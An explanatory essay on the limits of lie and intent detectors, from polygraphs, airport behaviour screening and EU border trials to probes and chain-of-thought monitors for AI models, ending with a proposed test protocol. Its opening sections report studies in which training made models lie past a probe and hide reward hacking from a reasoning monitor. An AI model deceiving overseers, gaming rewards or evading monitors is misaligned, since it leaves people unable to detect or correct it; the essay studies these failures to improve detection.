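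A third factor was how far training let the model depart from an earlier version of itself, which in this study was fairly honest. Developers often include a penalty to limit this. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty reduced lying towards zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Those answers also became repetitive, so a human reader might have noticed that something was wrong. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

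Even the model that lied 93% of the time could still be distinguished from an honest one. Many of its lies scored well above honest answers but just under the threshold, so a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. An overseer who kept the original threshold would have caught almost none of its lies.

The exact percentages may not carry over to other systems. Cundy and Gleave used one dataset, and their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their probe also analyzed the original model's activations as it processed each answer, not those of the newly trained model. The study therefore shows that training can change what a model writes until a fixed detector misses the lie, but not whether the trained model's own activations would still have revealed it. Lies by larger models could be easier or harder to detect, since probes tend to work better on these models but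 the models may also need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many developers also monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that this can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. They were looking for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. But when they penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to do this, the reasoning changed in ways that avoided the monitor.

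Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an accidental version of the same experiment. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have shown a great improvement, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

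In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. However, the penalized run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and its reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end. Training may also have removed certain words from the reasoning without making the model try to hide what it did, so the drop was not necessarily deception.

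### Deterrence and separation

Adaptation can also work in the detector's favour, if people who expect to fail a test decide not to do what it is meant to detect. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably has some value of this kind. It may deter security violations, discourage risky applicants and prompt admissions, although the support for this came from field reports and indirect evidence. These benefits depend on people believing that the test works, whether or not it does, so they are likely to be weakest against a trained spy who knows its limits. The council also warned that officials may come to believe in the test themselves and relax other precautions.

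Training can produce something similar in AI models, but only if the detector is accurate. The model that Cundy and Gleave trained with the 95% probe was mostly honest because lies rarely earned a good score. They recommend using a detector in training only if it catches more than 90% of relevant lies, and keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

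Some developers prefer to keep detectors out of training. The run in which Google's penalty could not reach the reasoning supports this policy. OpenAI reports that its models' reasoning is currently generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warns that this may change. One reason is that training pressure can reach the reasoning indirectly, a risk that *Monitoring Monitorability* lists alongside accidental pressure. In the toy experiments of *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalising a model's final answer for mentioning a form of cheating also removed the mention from its reasoning.

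A developer can also put pressure on a detector just by acting on its verdicts. Suppose a company discards every model that its detector flags and trains another until one passes. If every model is deceptive and the detector independently catches each one 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of the first five would pass is

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 0.41

or 41%. The company would then release a deceptive model with a clean result from a detector that it had never used in training. A second detector, which the company consulted only after choosing a model, could still catch it, provided that the two detectors don't miss the same lies.

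## Whether rare hostile intent can be read before an act

Airport officers and border guards want to stop people who intend harm before they act, and AI developers want to do the same with their models. This is harder than detecting a lie about the past, because nothing has happened yet that could confirm the judgment. Hostile intent is also rare, so even with an accurate detector, most of the people flagged will be harmless.

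### No event to check

Even a perfect detector of hostile intent could look unreliable, because people can abandon their plans or be stopped. Suppose that 100 travellers plan attacks and a perfect detector flags them all. If 40 change their minds, anyone who scores the detector against actual attacks will count 40 false alarms. If the police detain all 100, nobody attacks and every flag looks like a false alarm. The record would look the same if the police detained 100 travellers whom a detector had picked at random. Investigators could tell the two detectors apart by looking for weapons or incriminating messages.

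*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes a 2008 study of this problem for the Department of Defense. The study found no scientific evidence that signs of fear or nervousness reveal what someone will do later. According to the study, earlier claims of success wrongly counted finding drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as finding terrorists.

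Unlike the police, AI developers can copy a model, put the copy in a simulated workplace and let it act. This shows what the model would have done, as long as the copy behaves as it would in real use. But testing a detector on agents that do harm doesn't necessarily test whether it can detect intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes, for example, detected harm under way, which is useful, but this doesn't show that they can detect a plan to do harm later.

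### Statements of intention

Researchers can partly work around the fact that the act has not happened yet by studying what people say about their plans. A woman who says she is flying to Madrid for a conference she does not intend to attend is lying about her present purpose, and an experimenter who gave her this cover story knows it is false. Psychologists published the first experiment on false intentions only in 2011.

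Some cues to lies about the past may not work for lies about intentions. People describing something they did can draw on memories of what they saw and heard, but no such memories exist for a future trip, so an honest traveller with vague plans may have no more to describe than a liar. Interviewers can instead ask how the person planned the trip, for example how she chose the hotel. An honest traveller remembers doing this, while a liar may have prepared a story only about the trip itself. GAO mentions unanticipated questions of this kind among the more promising techniques. Asking for an account in reverse order may help detect lies about the past, but it did not help when researchers tried it on intentions.

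In an airport trial by Ormerod and Dando, agents who questioned passengers caught about two-thirds of the mock passengers. This is encouraging, but the mock passengers had false cover stories and no wish to hurt anyone, so the trial tested whether agents could find false stories. An attacker might travel under their own name, stay at the hotel they mention and lie only about why they came. Many harmless travellers also lie about their plans, perhaps to hide an affair or a job interview.

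A method for screening all passengers must also work on people whom nobody yet suspects. This rules out the concealed information test and the strategic use of evidence, because both depend on facts about a particular crime. The method must give a result before the flight leaves and still work once passengers know about it. Asking for checkable details looks more suitable, especially if software can compare the answers with bookings and other records.

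Time is a serious constraint too. The US airport agency assumed that one officer could assess 450 passengers an hour, or one every eight seconds. Its follow-up screening, which included a search and a conversation, took 13 minutes on average. Giving every passenger the follow-up screening would require nearly 100 times as many officers.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council calculated what would happen if a government agency gave a polygraph test to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which it thought was higher than anyone could expect in practice. The last two columns are derived from the Council's counts.

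| Threshold | Spies flagged (of 10) | Loyal staff flagged (of 9,990) | Precision | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 84.0% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 4.9% | 99.5% |

With the first threshold, the agency would have to investigate about 200 people for each spy it found. With the second, it would investigate only 41 people in total, but eight spies would pass the test and keep their jobs. Because only one employee in 1,000 is a spy, a test that passed everybody would be 99.9% correct.

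It is easier to see why precision is so low if we express it as odds. With the same symbols as before,

odds that a flagged case is deceptive = *b* / (1 − *b*) × TPR / FPR

The first part is the odds, before the test, that an employee is a spy, here 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The second part is how many times likelier the test is to flag a spy than a loyal employee. At the first threshold this ratio is 80% to 16%, or 5, so the odds that a flagged employee is a spy rise to 5 to 999. At the second threshold the ratio is about 51. For half of flagged employees to be spies, it would have to be 999.

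AI monitors may have better error rates, but they may also look for something rarer. Suppose that a monitor catches 95% of deceptive responses, wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and reads a million responses, of which 1 in 10,000 is deceptive. It will flag 95 of the 100 deceptive responses and 9,999 honest ones. Its precision is

95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.0094

or just under 1%. To bring this up to 50% without missing more deceptive responses, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 10,500.

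In this example, a developer also could not tell the deceptive model from an honest one by counting each model's total flags. A completely honest model would get 10,000 flags on average and the deceptive one 10,094. Even if the monitor's errors are independent, chance alone typically moves the total by about 100 either way, roughly as much as the difference between the two models.

### When a second test helps

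Doctors often screen with imperfect tests, though only occasionally for very rare conditions. According to the National Research Council, they either have a screening test far more accurate than the polygraph or can follow a positive result with a better test, which is usually more invasive or expensive. The council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

If a second test existed and the agency gave it to the 1,606 people flagged at the first threshold, the benefit would depend on how accurate the second test was and whether it made the same mistakes as the first.

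| Second test | Spies flagged by both tests | Loyal staff flagged by both tests | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the same mistakes as the first | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| As accurate as the first, with independent mistakes | 6.4 | 256 | 2.4% |
| Catches 95% of spies, wrongly flags 1% of loyal staff, with independent mistakes | 7.6 | 16 | 32% |

Repeating the polygraph might resemble the first row more than the second, because an employee terrified of a false accusation may be just as frightened the next time. Adding face or voice analysis could have the same weakness if it also responds to fear. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that critics warn such additions would compound errors.

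Even an excellent second test cannot catch the two spies who passed the first one if only those who failed are retested. The council therefore advised agencies to pay attention to missed cases, and to treat a failed polygraph at most as a reason for a detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against an employee. It saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening but found no serious research on doing so.

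An AI monitor's flags may be easier to follow up. Suppose the deceptive responses in the earlier example were false reports about completed tasks, and software could check each flagged report against the agent's logs. If this check caught 99% of false reports and wrongly flagged 0.1% of true ones, about 94 deceptive responses and 10 honest ones would remain flagged, for a precision of 90%. The weak first test would be worth using if running the log check on all million responses was impractical. But if the agent had only formed a plan, the logs might contain nothing to check.

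### Behaviour detection at US airports

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) introduced its behaviour detection programme at airports across the country in 2007. By 2012, about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million. Officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related states. They watched passengers in the queue, usually for less than 30 seconds each, and gave them points for the signs they showed. Passengers who reached a threshold were searched while officers chatted with them and looked for further signs. The officers called the police if a passenger reached a second threshold or, for example, had a forged document.

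GAO examined two years of records from 49 airports. Officers had selected about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those selected. The database had categories for reasons such as outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency, and one for "other", but none for terrorism.

These numbers don't prove that the programme failed. If no terrorists passed through those airports, even a perfect detector would have caught none, and the officers may have deterred some from trying. But for the same reason, the arrests don't show that officers could recognise someone planning an attack.

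The Department of Homeland Security, which runs the TSA, had commissioned a study to test the programme. The study, published in 2011, compared passengers whom officers selected for their behaviour with passengers they were supposed to select at random. It counted passengers as high-risk if they had a forged document or a serious prohibited item, or if the police arrested them. Depending on the measure, selection by behaviour was 4 to 52 times more likely to find a high-risk passenger.

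GAO found serious problems with this comparison. The officers who searched passengers knew which ones they had selected at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers in the random group also started with few or no points, so they were less likely to reach the threshold for calling the police, and only the police could make an arrest. At one airport, officers called out numbers that seemed random to them instead of using the proper procedure.

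If one passenger in 10 million were planning an attack, and selection by behaviour were 52 times as likely as random selection to find that person, which is the most favourable figure for the programme, still only about one in 190,000 selected passengers would be an attacker.

The study also reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with at least one high-risk outcome. When GAO reanalysed the data, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers without one of those outcomes. It considered the data too unreliable to show which signs worked. Officers also applied the signs inconsistently. Their referral rates ranged from none in two years to 26 per 160 hours worked.

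Officers may also have been responding to passengers' appearance. GAO describes a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country, where passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers selected for their behaviour with others of similar physical appearance. They concluded that the original result owed more to profiling than to behaviour. Of the 25 randomly selected US officers GAO interviewed, five said they had seen profiling at their own airport.

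The department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit the programme's funding. According to GAO, the department argued that experiments on lying did not reflect airport conditions and that unpublished research supported its methods. It said the officers were looking for fear and stress so they could send people for closer screening, and were not trying to identify liars or terrorists. It also warned that weakening one layer of security could damage the others.

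The department's objection to the experiments was reasonable, since students who lie in a laboratory may behave very differently from someone about to attack a plane. But it leaves the programme without good evidence from inside or outside the laboratory. GAO replied that it had reviewed research the department provided, and that the TSA's strategic plan described the goal as finding people "with the intent to do harm". The TSA could more easily defend the accuracy of a programme that sought only nervous passengers, but it would then have to show that attackers are more nervous than other passengers.

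The TSA later reduced the programme's funding and shortened its list of signs to 36, including how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) assessed all 178 sources the agency cited for the new list. Only three provided valid evidence for the signs they were cited for, and together they covered eight of the 36. Another 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. In a later report, GAO said the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its explosives-detection dogs but not of behaviour detection.

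*TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*, in The Fiscal Times, reported that about 2,660 officers were still working in the programme at the time. The agency pointed out that countries including Britain and Israel used similar methods. Their use elsewhere is weak support for the programme unless one of those countries has tested them properly.

### Lie detectors at European borders

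Between 2016 and 2019, the European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a project to speed up border checks. Travellers at home would answer questions from an animated police officer while software analysed their faces through a webcam. At the border, a guard would see a risk score and decide whether to investigate further.

*The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes how the developers built the lie detector. They recruited 32 people and told some to tell the truth and others to lie. The liars got false identities and packed a suitcase with a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions about themselves and their luggage. For each short segment of video, the software measured 38 features, such as blinking and reddening of the face, and a neural network learned to classify the segments.

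The network was right about 76% of the time for truth-tellers and 74% of the time for deceivers when tested on people who were not in its training data. But these averages come from only nine pairs of people, and accuracy for individual deceivers ranged from 10% to 100%. When the same people appeared in both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to about 95%, probably because the network had learned how those particular people looked, which would not help it classify anyone else.

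Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also used the developers' accuracy figures to calculate what share of the travellers flagged by the system would be liars at different base rates. If 5% of all travellers lied, about 14% of those flagged would be liars. If 1 in 10,000 lied, the share would be 0.03%. About a quarter of all travellers would have to lie for half of those flagged to be liars. The system would have detected only lies, so the project also had to assume that a traveller who lies is a risk.

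A reporter tried the system at the Serbian-Hungarian border for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). She answered all 16 questions honestly, and the system classified four of her answers as lies. The published 24% error rate for truth-tellers would predict about that many if it applied to each answer separately. A Hungarian policeman told her that the result suggested further checks, but nobody carried them out. She saw her results only because The Intercept requested them under privacy law.

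Official accounts of the trials are hard to reconcile with this. The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020), a written answer to the European Parliament, states that the project reported testing only on its own staff and that the research never envisaged piloting a working system. Yet CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, the project's closing summary on the EU's research website, describes extensive pilot tests in three countries. It reports that the work validated the basic concept but gives no accuracy figures. *Borderline decisions?* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) notes that nobody had published the results of the border tests. In 2023 an EU court refused to order full access to the project's documents, according to *iBorderCtrl*, an account by Patrick Breyer, the politician who brought the case.

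Work on the idea continued after the project ended. Biometric Update's *Travelers to EU may be subjected to AI lie detector* reports that the developers sold the technology through their own company, and that another consortium tested lie detection software until November 2021. But as of October 2024, no EU border used lie or emotion detectors in regular operation, according to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024).

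Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also found little information about the outcomes of earlier trials. They mention a British test of facial and thermal analysis at immigration desks in 2011, and tests of an automated interviewer called AVATAR at the southern US border and with European border guards. When results aren't published, developers can make the same promises for a new project without explaining how the last one turned out.

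### Spain's detector of false robbery reports

Spanish police wanted to know which robbery reports to question, because some people file false ones, for instance to claim insurance. This is easier than detecting hostile intent before an act. The alleged robbery is in the past, so investigators can look for evidence, and false reports are far more common than spies or terrorists.

Civio, a Spanish investigative newsroom, reports in *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI* (2025) that the developers of VeriPol, the police's text classifier, trained it on 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 588 were false. The classifier associated words such as "lawyer" and "insurance" with false reports, and mentions of buses or number plates with true ones. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*, the developers claimed that it wrongly flagged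 5 of every 100 true reports in the training data and missed 11 of every 100 false ones.

In June 2017, police in Murcia and Malaga tried out VeriPol. Civio reports that 83.54% of the people whose reports it flagged confessed to lying. New Atlas' *Software uses AI to detect bogus robbery reports* reports instead that police judged all 64 flagged reports false after questioning the people who made them. It adds that the two cities together had previously found an average of about 15 false reports in the whole of June.

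The increase suggests that VeriPol helped police find false reports they would otherwise have missed, although the extra questioning may have caused some of it. But like polygraph studies that rely on confessions, the trial doesn't show how many liars the software missed. Some people may also have withdrawn a true report under pressure. The labels relied on confessions from the start, since AlgorithmWatch says police classed a report as false only once the person admitted it.

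The base rate was another problem. More than half of the training reports were false. In a sample like that, if VeriPol's claimed error rates held, about 95% of the reports it flagged would be false. But in 2019, police analysed 49,702 reports with VeriPol and concluded, with the help of other methods, that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. At that base rate, the same error rates would mean that only about 47% of flagged reports were false. The actual base rate was probably higher than 4.7%, because police won't have identified every false report.

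Researchers at the University of Valencia raised other objections in 2024. They pointed out that police officers write the reports, so the software was analysing the officer's words rather than those of the person who might be lying. They also criticised the small training sample and the lack of public information about how the system worked. By 2022, police were using VeriPol on only 3,762 reports a year, and they stopped using it on 21 October 2024. The interior ministry said this was because VeriPol was not valid in court proceedings.

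### Judging what a user means to do

A chatbot faces a similar problem when someone asks which household chemicals produce poisonous gas if mixed. A parent who wants to store them safely and a person who wants to hurt someone may type the same words. If so, no model, however capable, can tell them apart from the message alone. Earlier messages may help, but a user with bad intentions can avoid mentioning them or invent an innocent reason.

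Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask such a question mean harm, and that a chatbot refuses 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. Out of a million people, it will refuse 90 who mean harm and 49,995 who don't. Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences. If *p* is the chance that the user means harm, *H* the harm that a refusal would prevent and *C* the cost of refusing an innocent user, a refusal does more good than harm when

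*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If a user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meaning harm, *H* must be at least 9,999 times *C*. Detailed instructions for a biological weapon might meet this condition even if almost everyone who asks is harmless, but a warning about cleaning products would not, particularly since the same information is printed on the bottle. A developer can therefore base many refusals on how dangerous the answer is, which is much easier to assess than what the user intends.

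Researchers can measure wrongful refusals by writing harmless requests that sound dangerous and counting how many a model refuses. They can't measure missed hostile intent in the same way, because a researcher who writes a dangerous request doesn't intend to carry out the harm. Such a test can show whether the model recognises dangerous requests, but not whether it can recognise dangerous people who ask ordinary questions.

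The lack of proof about intent matters most in war. If soldiers destroy an approaching car because software rated it hostile, they can't find out whether the driver would have attacked, even if they find a weapon in the wreckage. If they find nothing, the driver may still have been scouting for someone else. An army that records everyone it strikes as hostile, and then uses those records to evaluate the software, will count every strike as a correct prediction, including those on people who meant no harm.

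## What a claim to detect intent should have to show

A company that sells a lie detector can usually quote a high accuracy figure from its own test. In 2003 the National Research Council expected many new techniques to be oversold in this way, and advised government agencies not to rely on a technique until independent scientists had evaluated it. The failures of polygraphs, airport screening and AI probes suggest what such an evaluation should include.

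### A test protocol

The developer first has to make a claim that a test could prove wrong. "Detects deception" is too vague. A better claim would be that a monitor flags at least 80% of an AI agent's false reports of finished work and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its true ones. The test should then meet eight requirements:

1. Establish which cases are deceptive without using the detector's verdicts, and investigate flagged and unflagged cases in the same way. Otherwise the test repeats the polygraph's confession problem, in which nobody counts the liars who passed.
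2. Keep the people who run and score the test from knowing which cases are deceptive. They should also report a result for every case, including the hard ones.
3. Include kinds of deception that the developers didn't use. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors did far worse on new kinds of lie than on familiar ones.
4. Give some subjects a reason to evade the detector and time to prepare, and report their results separately. A text classifier can fail badly once a language model rewords lies to fool it.
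5. Fix the threshold before the test, and report the true and false positive rates at that threshold. An error in setting the threshold made Apollo's probe look much better than it was.
6. Estimate how common deception will be in use, and work out how many of the flagged cases will be honest. VeriPol's developers trained it on a far higher share of false reports than Spanish police later found.
7. Try a simple alternative on the same cases. For one set of AI lies, just checking whether a reply denied knowledge worked almost as well as a probe.
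8. Have people with no stake in the result run the test, and commit them to publishing it. Nobody has published the results of iBorderCtrl's tests at European borders.

A test on people could use a fake detector as the simple alternative. The National Research Council suggested comparing the polygraph with a bogus one, without telling the examiner or the subject that the output might be bogus. An agency should also check whether a detector adds anything to what the agency already knows from interviews and records. The council found essentially no evidence that the polygraph adds anything to that information.

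A detector of hostile intent can't fully meet the first requirement, because nobody can recruit a sample of real attackers. A test on volunteers with false cover stories supports only a claim about detecting false cover stories. False alarms are much easier to measure. Almost all air travellers are harmless, so an airport could run the detector on several thousand of them, take no action, and count every flag as a false alarm.

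### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a detector flags none of *n* honest cases. Its false positive rate could still be above zero, because a short test may miss a rare error. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit, the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible. The limit is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean result on 300 honest cases therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 honest cases without an error, since

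0.999<sup>3,000</sup> ≈ 0.05

If the detector does make errors, the test has to be larger:

| False alarms in the test | Honest cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |

A good detector can also fail the test by chance. One with a true false positive rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 3,000 honest cases. Its developer should plan a larger test from the start, because repeating the small one until it produces no errors would prove nothing.

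The cases also have to be independent. If 30 people make 100 statements each, the 3,000 statements are not independent, because someone who looks nervous in one will probably look nervous in the next. A rough correction is to divide the number of statements by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of statements per person and *r* is the correlation between results for the same person. If *r* is 0.1, the 3,000 statements are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and even if the test produced no false positives, a false positive rate as high as 1.1% would still be plausible.

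Showing that a detector catches most lies takes fewer cases. If it catches 29 lies out of 29, its true positive rate is probably above 90%, because a detector with a 90% rate would have just under a 5% chance of catching them all (0.9<sup>29</sup>). But testers would need 29 lies of each kind the developer claims to detect, and as many again from subjects who had prepared to evade the detector.

### How much proof each use needs

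An organisation can tolerate more false alarms if each one does little harm. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agency's employees is a spy, and the agency screens them all with a detector that catches 80% of spies. If a flag leads only to a discreet check of records, the agency might accept flagging 19 innocent people for every spy. If flagged employees lose their jobs, it might accept flagging only one innocent person for every nine spies. The table shows what these choices would require. The precision figures are only illustrations.

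| What happens to flagged people | Precision required | Highest false positive rate allowed | Honest cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of records | 5% | 1.5% | 200 |
| Formal investigation | 50% | 0.08% | 3,700 |
| Dismissal | 90% | 0.009% | 34,000 |

Few developers could run the last test, which is one reason not to dismiss anyone on a detector's result alone. An arrest should also require evidence about the particular suspect. A flag shows only that the suspect resembles the liars in some sample, and the suspect can't easily challenge that resemblance.

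The agency should choose the row based on what happens to flagged people, which may differ from its official policy. Defense One (2025) reports that agencies don't treat polygraph results as conclusive, yet an examiner's impression that an applicant was evasive can stall or end the application.

A company that uses a lie detector to decide whether to release an AI model has the opposite worry. A false alarm may mean a delay, but a false clearance could release a dangerous model. The company therefore needs to know how much a clean result should reassure it:

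odds of deception after a clean result = odds before × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR)

Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous goal, and its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. If the detector catches 80% of models hiding dangerous goals, a clean result cuts the chance to 2.3%. If it catches 80% of models trained to lie in experiments but only 30% of models with goals of their own, a clean result cuts the chance only to 7.6%. So the most important figure is the true positive rate on the most worrying kind of deception, for which researchers have the fewest labelled examples.

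### Principles from AI researchers

About 25 AI researchers discussed standards for deception detectors in San Francisco in February 2026. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), they considered 15 principles and treated five as essential. Under these five, researchers should say what their method is meant to detect, how they know whether a model is lying, and what kinds of input they tested. They should also report how well the method works on other kinds of data and what changes in the world would make it stop working.

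These five principles cover the labels and transfer, but none requires an outside tester or a simple baseline. Seven researchers voted to require a statement of the intended balance between false positives and false negatives, five called it nice to have, and two chose neither option. One participant suggested requiring it only for methods in use.

Participants were least willing to require tests of what happens when developers train a model against the detector. Nine of 16 votes were to drop this principle, mainly because participants considered it a major research question in its own right. One participant proposed that authors just state whether they claim their method is safe to train against.

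That seems reasonable for a paper introducing a new technique. It would not be enough for a company that wants to use the detector in training, because Cundy and Gleave's models readily learned to produce lies that their probe missed. The participants thought that a company's safety claims about a released model should meet a higher standard than exploratory research.

One discussion group also ranked about 30 ideas for tests. Its favourite was a contest in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without triggering another team's monitor. The second team can question the model. The contest would meet several of the protocol's requirements, because the first team knows what the model is hiding and wants it to evade detection.

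### The Pentagon's AI-assisted polygraph

The US Department of Defense wants to build a new lie detector for screening. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*, reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency requested $30.3 million for 2027 to 2031, including $6.42 million for the first year. Congress had not approved the request by late September 2026.

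The project, known as Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, would use AI to score examinations. It would also develop "standoff sensing", measuring the body without attaching anything to it. The department chose two companies to build prototypes in 2023. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, and the other's device tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. The agency would use the new tools to vet staff and detect insider threats.

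*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's report on the plan, quotes three sceptical academics. Kyri Kotsoglou calls it a misguided attempt to reduce something complex to something tangible. Sophie van der Zee says that "if you know how it works, you can beat it". Nobody has established how often trained people beat even the current polygraph, so her claim goes further than the evidence. Marion Oswald fears that the agency will use the technology as a psychological prop. The Pentagon has recently given polygraph tests to about 50 officers after leaks to the press.

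The plans may also have changed. Sternstein reported that, according to declassified slides, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools as of July to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. In a statement given to Defense News on 30 September and published on 5 October, the agency said its current research does not include generative AI, large language models, voice analysis or facial expression analysis. It added that it would keep monitoring such technologies. It did not mention other models in the slides that look for patterns of "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language.

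The statement rules out some of the methods with the weakest scientific support. But it leaves AI scoring and remote sensing, the two main parts of the budget request, and neither has good evidence for use in screening. The National Research Council thought computerised scoring could improve the polygraph in theory, though probably only modestly. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed radar, thermal imaging and eye tracking, and found most such methods unproven for detecting deception and none mature. A camera may measure a person's pulse accurately without showing why it is fast. The Federation of American Scientists (2021), which summarises JASON's review, adds that JASON did not consider the polygraph useful for screening or for remote use.

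The agency would first have to define its target, since an "insider threat" could be a spy, someone who talks to reporters, or an employee planning violence. It would then need labels, and taking them from past examinations could bring back the confession problem. None of the federal screening programmes the council reviewed collected data in a form that could show how accurate their tests were.

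Measuring false alarms would be easier. The Department of Defense carried out more than 43,000 polygraph tests in one year around 2011, most of them for screening, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2012). At that rate, one month of tests would provide over 3,000 cases. The department could run the new software alongside them without acting on its verdicts. If the software is meant to detect spying, the department could treat nearly all the subjects as innocent. Among 43,000 innocent people, a false positive rate of 16% would produce about 6,900 false alarms, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 43.

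To estimate how many spies the software catches, the agency would need to test it on volunteers who have something to hide, are rewarded for hiding it and are trained in countermeasures. An outside body should run that test. The agency had not told MIT Technology Review which technologies it would use, and neither the reported budget details nor its statement to Defense News describes such a test.

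### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists high-risk systems in *Annex III*. The list includes AI that police, border or asylum authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools", where other laws permit such tools. It also includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. Software that claims to detect hostile intent in a traveller's face would therefore count as high-risk.

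According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, software that analyses a traveller's answers and gives the officer a credibility indicator is high-risk, even though the officer conducts the interview. Software that only transcribes the answers falls outside the rules on polygraph-like tools. The Commission gives police no exemption for software that judges a suspect's credibility from tiny facial expressions or eye movements. It treats software differently if it only flags changes in tone without drawing a conclusion about truthfulness, although such software may still count as emotion recognition. A vendor might therefore try to avoid the rules on lie detectors by leaving the conclusion to the officer.

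Most of the requirements for these systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems in Annex III, 16 months later than planned. Developers will then have to manage risks, document their systems, allow for human oversight and declare the systems' accuracy. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the version adopted in 2024 lets developers of polygraph-like tools assess their own compliance. It also exempts systems used only for defence or national security.

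Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer whose software looks for fear as a sign of lying would find it hard to argue that the software is exempt because lying is not an emotion.

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using lie detectors on staff or applicants, with exceptions for some security and drug companies and some investigations of theft. The law exempts government employers. Its definition of a lie detector includes similar devices that give an opinion on someone's honesty, so it could cover AI software.

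American courts usually exclude polygraph results, according to NewsNation's *Pentagon is the latest agency to announce a leak investigation*. In 1998 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on them in military trials. Neither rule prevents the Pentagon from screening its own staff with an unproven detector.

### Whether the standard would block useful tools

Security officials may object that they can't wait for perfect evidence. In Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs* (2026), an interviewee says of the polygraph, "It's the only tool that we've got", and expects AI to produce a better one. An imperfect detector might still catch a spy whom every other method missed. It might also deter people or prompt them to admit wrongdoing. Demanding thousands of test cases would also favour large companies over small ones with better ideas.

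The protocol requires the developer to know how often the detector is wrong, but the detector doesn't have to be perfect. A test with a few hundred honest cases could justify using it to decide whose records to check. An agency that can't run even that test can't know whether the detector does better than choosing people at random.

Researchers can also test whether a detector is useful mainly because it prompts admissions, by comparing it with a fake device that people believe is real. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is one. JASON joked that a cardboard box covered in aluminium foil would be far cheaper than a voice stress analyser and could work just as well on people who believed in it. If the box did as well in a trial, the agency would have no reason to pay for the AI. But it would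 still have to decide whether to deceive its own staff, and the box would stop working once they found out.

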